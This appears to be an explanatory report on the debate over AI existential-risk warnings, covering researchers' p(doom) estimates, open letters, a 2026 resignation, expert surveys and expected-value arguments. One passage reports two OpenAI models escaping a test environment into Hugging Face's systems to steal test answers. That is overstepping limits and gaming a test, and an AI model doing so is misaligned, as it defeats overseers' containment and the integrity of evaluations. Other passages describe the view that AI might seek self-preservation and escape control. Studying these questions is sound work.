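# Should AI researchers endorse or dismiss existential-risk warnings? The arguments, and the effects on credibility, policy and funding

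## What are the warnings, and how has the AI research community answered them?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that future AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The risk of either outcome is called existential risk. Since 2023, the heads of leading AI companies and several of the field's most cited scientists have publicly warned of this danger, and a few employees have resigned over it. Other researchers think the danger is science fiction or advertising. The dispute is partly about what future systems will be able to do, and partly about what researchers should say in public about a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

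Researchers endorse a warning when they say publicly that the risk is serious enough to warrant action now, and dismiss it when they say publicly that the risk is negligible or too speculative to deserve attention or policy. They can also take various middle positions, which treat the risk as a legitimate research question without making it the field's main public message.

People in the debate often summarize their view as p(doom), the probability they put on AI leading to an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has given less than 0.01%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more than 95%. The numbers are hard to compare because people are often answering different questions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says 50% if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms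 all humans at most cognitive tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions and over 50% on his own reasoning alone. Estimates also depend on what counts as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions, put about a 50% chance on humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance on extinction.

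### Risk, priority and remedy

Researchers who "endorse" a warning may be agreeing to quite different things. They may accept that the chance of catastrophe is not negligible, that governments and researchers should rank this danger among the world's most important problems, or that it calls for a remedy such as a pause in training, a ban or a treaty.

Researchers can agree with one of these without agreeing with the others. One might put the risk at 5% and still think nobody can do useful work on it yet. Another might want the risk at the top of the agenda but oppose a pause by any single company, because less careful rivals would take the lead. People can even support a remedy while staying vague about the risk, as many employees of AI companies did in July 2026.

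Much of the dispute confuses whether AI could cause a catastrophe with whether that risk should be a priority. The linguist Emily Bender has called AI doomsaying a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Her objection is to the priority given to existential risk, and it could be right even if the risk were 10%. It does not show that catastrophe is impossible, and an argument that catastrophe is possible does not answer it.

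Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher and teacher, has raised different objections at different times, so anyone citing his view has to say which one they mean. His most famous remark dates from February 2015, when he was at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. He accepted in the same interview that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. By June 2023 he was questioning the risk itself. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", though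 he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed. In December 2025, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he criticized the warnings, saying they cause real harm when they exaggerate.

### From reassurance to a research agenda

In 2008 the warnings came mostly from outside the field, and the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set out to examine them. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel of leading researchers that met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng.

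The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of control. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported a suggestion that researchers tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn attention to shorter-term problems. This comes close to dismissing the warnings, but the panelists also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do would be valuable, and some wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion itself.

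In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had found the outside warnings "too alarmist", but reported that "a good fraction of AI researchers" had since changed their minds. He said the main reason was that machines were at last starting to see and hear. He added that there was no consensus on what to do.

The open letter of January 2015 grew out of that period. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, drafted it, and the physicist Max Tegmark circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. He wanted common ground between people who saw a serious existential risk and people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who felt that one-sided press coverage was maligning the field. The letter praised AI's possible benefits, called for research on avoiding its pitfalls, and came with a twelve-page list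 of research questions, including how people might keep control of very capable systems. Over 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter took a middle course, committing signatories to little more than the view that the problem deserved study.

### The letters of 2023 to 2026

The next letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, proposed a remedy by calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (reproduced in Stein-Perlman, 2023, *FLI open letter*). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the start. Within days, the Future of Life Institute (2023) conceded that "[n]ot all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent" and that pranksters had added some false names before publication. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone was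 worried, but weaker evidence that they wanted a pause of exactly six months.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a warning that proposed no remedy. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many shared that concern. David Krueger, the AI researcher who proposed the format, thought a single sentence would draw a broader consensus than a longer letter. The heads of AI companies could sign it without promising to stop anything, and several did. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind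 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic alongside Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader from Meta had signed.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again proposed a remedy, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined this time by Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The call had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of the institute's next newsletter.

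The statement is short, but its signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, by the institute's press officer (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell read it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The two readings differ a good deal in practice, because Russell's version amounts to a licensing rule if safety can be shown soon, though both signatories have asked for a ban of unknown length if it cannot.

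In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, employees of AI developers wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

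The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. An early count based on LinkedIn staff totals found that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

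The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The letter also does not use the word "extinction". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, since people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the letter played down the danger. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance of 90% or more. He argued that if engineers disagreed in a similar way about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad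 if their joint statement opened with better commutes. He accepts that the letter needed this wording to attract signatures, but objects to its lack of candour.

### The September 2026 resignation

Six weeks later, on Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why on X in blunter language. He had spent three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before about 2030, and that executives who soften their language for the press express fear in private. He proposed a coordinated slowdown, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety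 message*, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but it was unusual for senior colleagues who were staying to agree with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger replied, "Jacob is correct here," and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was talking about future systems, and Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* notes that he called the risk from existing models "low". Samuel Marks, another safety lead at the company, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".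 A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly one million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The three posts made nearly the same argument. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, because the American public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. Lichtenberg also points out that a false warning can spread as easily as a true one, so the view count is not evidence that Coxon was right.

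Commentators mostly saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", in the words of Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion.

The view that these warnings are marketing fits Coxon poorly. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His case does not rule out a financial motive among the colleagues who stayed. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the idea of a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false", because researchers held these fears decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. His argument is good on where the fears came from but weaker on why a company might find it useful to air them now,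 and he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

On the other reading, Hubinger blundered by saying publicly what his colleagues normally keep among themselves, though he was hardly the first to do so. Hinton's 10–20% estimate had been public for years, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The trouble was probably more that people outside the labs understand such numbers differently. Inside a lab, as Axios explains, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport heard a threat, as he wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This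 Is Not Okay*. A columnist in Fortune (2026) took the danger seriously but complained that Coxon had offered no proof and nothing specific for regulators to act on.

Hubinger's tact and motives have no bearing on whether 10% is a reasonable estimate. Some researchers did address the estimate. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to work on reducing that risk.

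### Credibility, policy and funding

Whichever stance researchers take may affect their credibility, meaning how competent, honest, careful and unbiased the public and policymakers think they are. It may also affect what governments do and whether money goes to AI companies, university departments or AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

Credibility, policy and funding need not move together, because different people decide them. Hubinger's post appalled Newport, but the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders both took up its warning within about two days. A warning can reduce trust in the speaker and still influence legislators. It might also increase funding for either safety research or AI companies, because the fear that leads a donor to pay for the research may persuade an investor that the company voicing it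 has built something powerful. Ng suspects that persuading investors is one motive for the warnings.

The reassurance that the AAAI panel suggested in 2009 did the field little harm while progress was slow, but anyone who repeated it risked some credibility on a forecast that many researchers gave up within about five years. Looking careful can also conflict with being candid. Coxon says that senior people moderate their language "to sound sensible". If he is right, the wording that makes them look careful now will make them look dishonest when their private opinions become known.

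## What do AI researchers themselves believe?

Both sides of the dispute say the field agrees with them. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", based on a University College London (UCL) survey of almost 4,000 researchers about their worries. Each claim has some support, largely because the surveys used different questions.

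### Asking about catastrophe

People have argued over polls of AI experts for at least ten years. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about the arrival of highly intelligent machines and then of superintelligence. The experts estimated a chance of about one in three that this development would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

Etzioni thought senior researchers would see things differently. In 2016 he wrote to 193 fellows of AAAI, gave them Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and asked when they expected it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. In MIT Technology Review, Etzioni took this to mean that the experts saw no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that he had asked when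 superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years can be very worried about it, and "more than 25 years" covers both 30 years and 500.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers about danger in a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 their organisation, AI Impacts, invited everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. It offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. The invitation mentioned the future of AI but not its risks. Nearly everyone who took part answered a question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. They also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

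| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

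The median hardly changes, but in the last row, people asked about loss of control gave a higher median than people asked the general question. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

Wording changed the timing forecasts much more. The researchers gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when they were shown the odds of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning.

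Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that this explains the 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her reply is reasonable, but the 5% is still a rough expression of concern rather than a measurement suitable for calculations.

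### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey's questions and refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for people who would. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone.

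Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. According to the FAQ, people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried. If that were true, the public would have good reason to relax, but even rough guesses are enough to show that it is false.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption that such machines will exist applies only to the first row of the table. The other three questions do not include that assumption, and their medians are no lower. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely concedes it by calling the forecasts "rough estimates".

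Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that sceptics stayed away while worried researchers took part. AI Impacts checked for an excess of worried respondents by looking only at those who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%. The missing sceptics are harder to count, but a tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of the people who did not reply had refused because of their opinions. If all of them put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, about 53% of the researchers would still give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% in the published results.

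Critics have also objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk. Grace says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders.

### Asking for the main worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues objected to asking for probabilities because they thought it hid the variety and uncertainty of researchers' opinions. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. The paper was published in March 2026, but the answers date from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

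The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers, without offering payment, and kept 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered this question. The paper's response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey. The responses kept were about 4% of the people invited, a lower rate than AI Impacts achieved.

Team members sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, and "alignment and control" got 4.0%.

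The 3.4% covers only a narrow category. The team put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment (1.0%) and "AGI is approaching but we are not ready" under safety (1.6%). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. AI Impacts would have counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Together, the categories for existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, safety, and superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) add up to 12%. The true figure must be lower, because some answers had more than one label and some people probably had milder problems in mind.

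Letting researchers name only one worry also makes every worry look rare. Only 4.5% named bias, 4.0% privacy and 1.3% environmental harm. People who quote the 3% to show that researchers do not believe in existential risk are making the same mistake as someone who concludes from the 4.5% that researchers think biased algorithms are a myth.

### How both results can be true

Someone can easily give AI a 5% chance of ending humanity and name something else as their main worry. They may be certain that fake videos are already misleading voters, so misinformation would rank above extinction if they judged by likelihood alone. Extinction would rank far higher if they multiplied likelihood by the number of deaths, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million, but most people do not decide what to worry about that way.

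About half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian control and inequality came next. AI escaping human control was not in the top five, even though the survey's median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%.

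Researchers can also take a danger seriously without thinking it the best thing to work on. Grace and colleagues presented survey respondents with Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people what they asked for and not what they wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

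The two surveys may agree about how many researchers are very worried. One in ten AI Impacts respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 25% or more. If only those people named it as their main worry, the UCL figure would be about 10%, between its narrow count of 3.4% and its generous count of 12%. This is only a rough check because the samples differ, but it removes most of the apparent conflict.

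### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the beliefs behind experts' differing risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. The respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control.

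Respondents agreed more than the two clusters suggest. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can find a danger exaggerated and still want the people building the technology to think about it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, were less likely to think that people can always just turn AI off (15%,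 against 41% of the rest).

The evidence that ignorance causes the scepticism is thin, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worried people also have more reason to read about the subject. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, who know these terms because of their jobs and would produce some of the correlation. Field also had people read short passages, including an excerpt from Russell and a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and their opinions barely moved. If a lack of information were the main problem, the reading would probably have changed their opinions more, though a few minutes with one passage is a weak test.

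Researchers' different expectations about the rate of AI progress may better explain some of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which these experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans. Similarly, in the UCL results, 5% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

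The size of the catastrophe matters as much as the speed of progress. The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also used a low threshold. In this Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers both misuse and systems acting against human intentions, a 21.5% chance.

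A "catastrophic outcome" in that study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The study is useful for ranking dangers, but its figures are not estimates of p(doom) or the chance of extinction.

### What researchers say in public

Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey anonymously, and they may say something different under their own names. Krueger, in *Facing ai extinction*, described a culture that discouraged the subject. He at first assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, but after ten years in the field he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. AI had gone through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they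 succeeded in replicating human intelligence and worked on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. He wrote that when outsiders raised the old question, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, often without knowing the arguments themselves. Krueger also thinks the concern is easier to dismiss because no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone.

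Field's finding that many researchers do not know the safety literature fits this account. But Krueger is explaining the opinions of people he disagrees with. A sceptic could explain in a similar way the opinions of safety researchers whose friends and employers expect them to be worried, and neither explanation shows who is right about the risk.

There is some evidence that people still hide their concern. The Center for AI Safety kept its statement to one sentence partly because people were hiding theirs. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, though they may have been more afraid of annoying their employers than of looking foolish.

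In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon complains that senior people who speak publicly soften their wording. This is one man's account of private conversations, although several of his colleagues supported his broader warning. Some researchers at other companies are also blunt in public. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

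Employers have conflicting reasons to influence what their staff say. A company may not want to frighten customers and regulators, or it may want investors to hear how powerful its products will be. In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4%), and almost none named environmental harm.

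The surveys show little difference between researchers in industry and academia on extinction risk. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk, and AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both. This is weak evidence against pressure from employers, because such pressure should affect anonymous answers least. Detecting it would require comparing what the same people say privately and publicly, which none of these surveys did. "Industry" also includes far more than the few companies building the most powerful models.

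### What "the field believes" can mean

What AI researchers believe depends partly on who counts as one. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the AI Impacts survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. The UCL team surveyed a wider group, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other subjects. Neither sample can represent the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, whose opinions deserve attention because they know the newest systems best. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to join a company that presents itself as careful about safety.

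Both large surveys also predate the letters and resignations of 2026. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and the FAQ listed the results as coming soon. Researchers did not grow more worried as AI improved between 2022 and 2023. The share who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, even though the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

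Support for slowing down may have grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. The two questions are too different to prove a change of mind, since a person might want to restrain a few leading companies and still welcome faster progress elsewhere. Far more of the 2023 respondents (70%) supported the milder step of giving AI safety research a higher priority in society. The survey defined that research broadly enough to include work on making algorithms easier to understand.

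Most AI researchers therefore think AI might cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, if "might" means a chance of about one in twenty. Most do not expect one, since 68% of the AI Impacts respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The one-in-twenty estimate may also be wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast badly even in their own subject, and these researchers' answers varied so widely that most must be far from correct. Still, the surveys contradict anyone who dismisses the warnings on the grounds that serious researchers do not believe them.

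## What is the case for endorsing the warnings?

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% still has to decide whether to say so in public and whether to call for any action. Those in favor of speaking up argue that missing a real danger would do far more harm than raising a false alarm, and that insiders owe the truth to everyone they may be endangering. They add that preparation takes years and that the public takes experts' silence as reassurance. These arguments give researchers much stronger reason not to dismiss the warnings than to endorse them.

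### The cost of being wrong

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, starts from the ordinary safety rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than running unneeded tests. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones.

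Price compares AI to the emergency room, arguing that researchers who dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than those who raise it, because everyone may die if they dismiss it wrongly. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, had already applied this argument to the journal Nature, which had called talk of existential risk fearmongering. They objected that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the risk with enough certainty, and that nobody else had managed it either. They took no position on how large the risk is.

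Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the shuttle's boosters, had predicted the failure six months earlier, and they argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100.

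Price suggests holding AI to a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. By that standard, even LeCun's upper estimate of 0.01% is a thousand times too high.

The comparison has limits, and Price admits some of them. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and major AI scientists disagree about the risk. His advice to listen to experts therefore settles little, and the argument has to rest on wrongly dismissing the warnings being more harmful than wrongly heeding them.

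Very low estimates are also hard to trust because they assume that the reasoning behind them is right, and it may not be. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) illustrates this problem with the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.06%, most of which comes from the possible mistake. Few arguments about future technology deserve even 99% confidence. The same correction also lowers very high estimates, such as Yudkowsky's 95%.

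These arguments make confident dismissal hard to defend. But a researcher who says "I don't know, and we should find out" meets Price's standard without endorsing the warnings.

### When endorsing is worth the cost

Whether to go further depends on what endorsing would achieve. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of endorsing the warnings, which researchers pay whether or not the danger is real. Let *e* be the chance that their endorsement averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Endorsing is worth it if

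*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the loss is a thousand times the cost. If endorsing is certain to work (*e* = 1), *p* has to exceed only 0.1%. If it has a 1% chance of working (*e* = 0.01), *p* has to exceed 10%. Solving for *e* instead gives the chance of success that people with different estimates of *p* would need.

| Estimate of *p* | Whose estimate | Endorsing is worth it if *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
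| 0.01% | LeCun's upper limit | Never worth it, even if certain to work |
| 5% | Median in the AI Impacts survey | 2% |
| 10% | Hubinger's lower limit | 1% |
| 95% | Yudkowsky's lower limit | 0.1% |

The estimates in the table are not strictly comparable, but the differences between them matter less than the uncertainty about *e*. Raising the estimate from 5% to 10% only halves the chance of success required to justify endorsing, whereas reasonable people could disagree about *e* by a factor of a thousand. The case for endorsing therefore depends largely on whether warnings work.

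The ratio of a thousand is also an assumption. If the loss is eight billion deaths, that ratio makes endorsing a warning as harmful as eight million deaths. This is absurd if the only harm is embarrassment, but less so if the warning delays useful technology. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI could prevent one in eight of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to nearly eight million deaths. But that delay would happen only if governments acted on the warning. A warning that everyone ignores does little harm or good, so in practice *C* tends to rise with *e*.

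A warning can also backfire. If it persuades governments or investors that AI is a source of enormous power, they may race to build it, which would make *e* negative. A higher *p* would then make endorsing worse. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of existential risk, uses the term "response risk" for the related danger that drastic remedies themselves cause harm.

The closest published calculation is about spending. Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then adjusts for how much risk the spending would remove. His central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction in about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would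 remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

That number depends on how effective the spending is assumed to be. The best amount falls to zero if spending works one-fifth as well, or if the risk is 0.1%. Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should give up at least 10% of consumption each year to escape even a 1% risk. Their estimate assumes a remedy that removes the danger completely, which no public statement can do.

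### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

Critics think arguments like Price's lead to a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a big enough loss can outweigh any improbability, people would have to hand their wallets to any stranger who threatened to torture a trillion people. The name comes from Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

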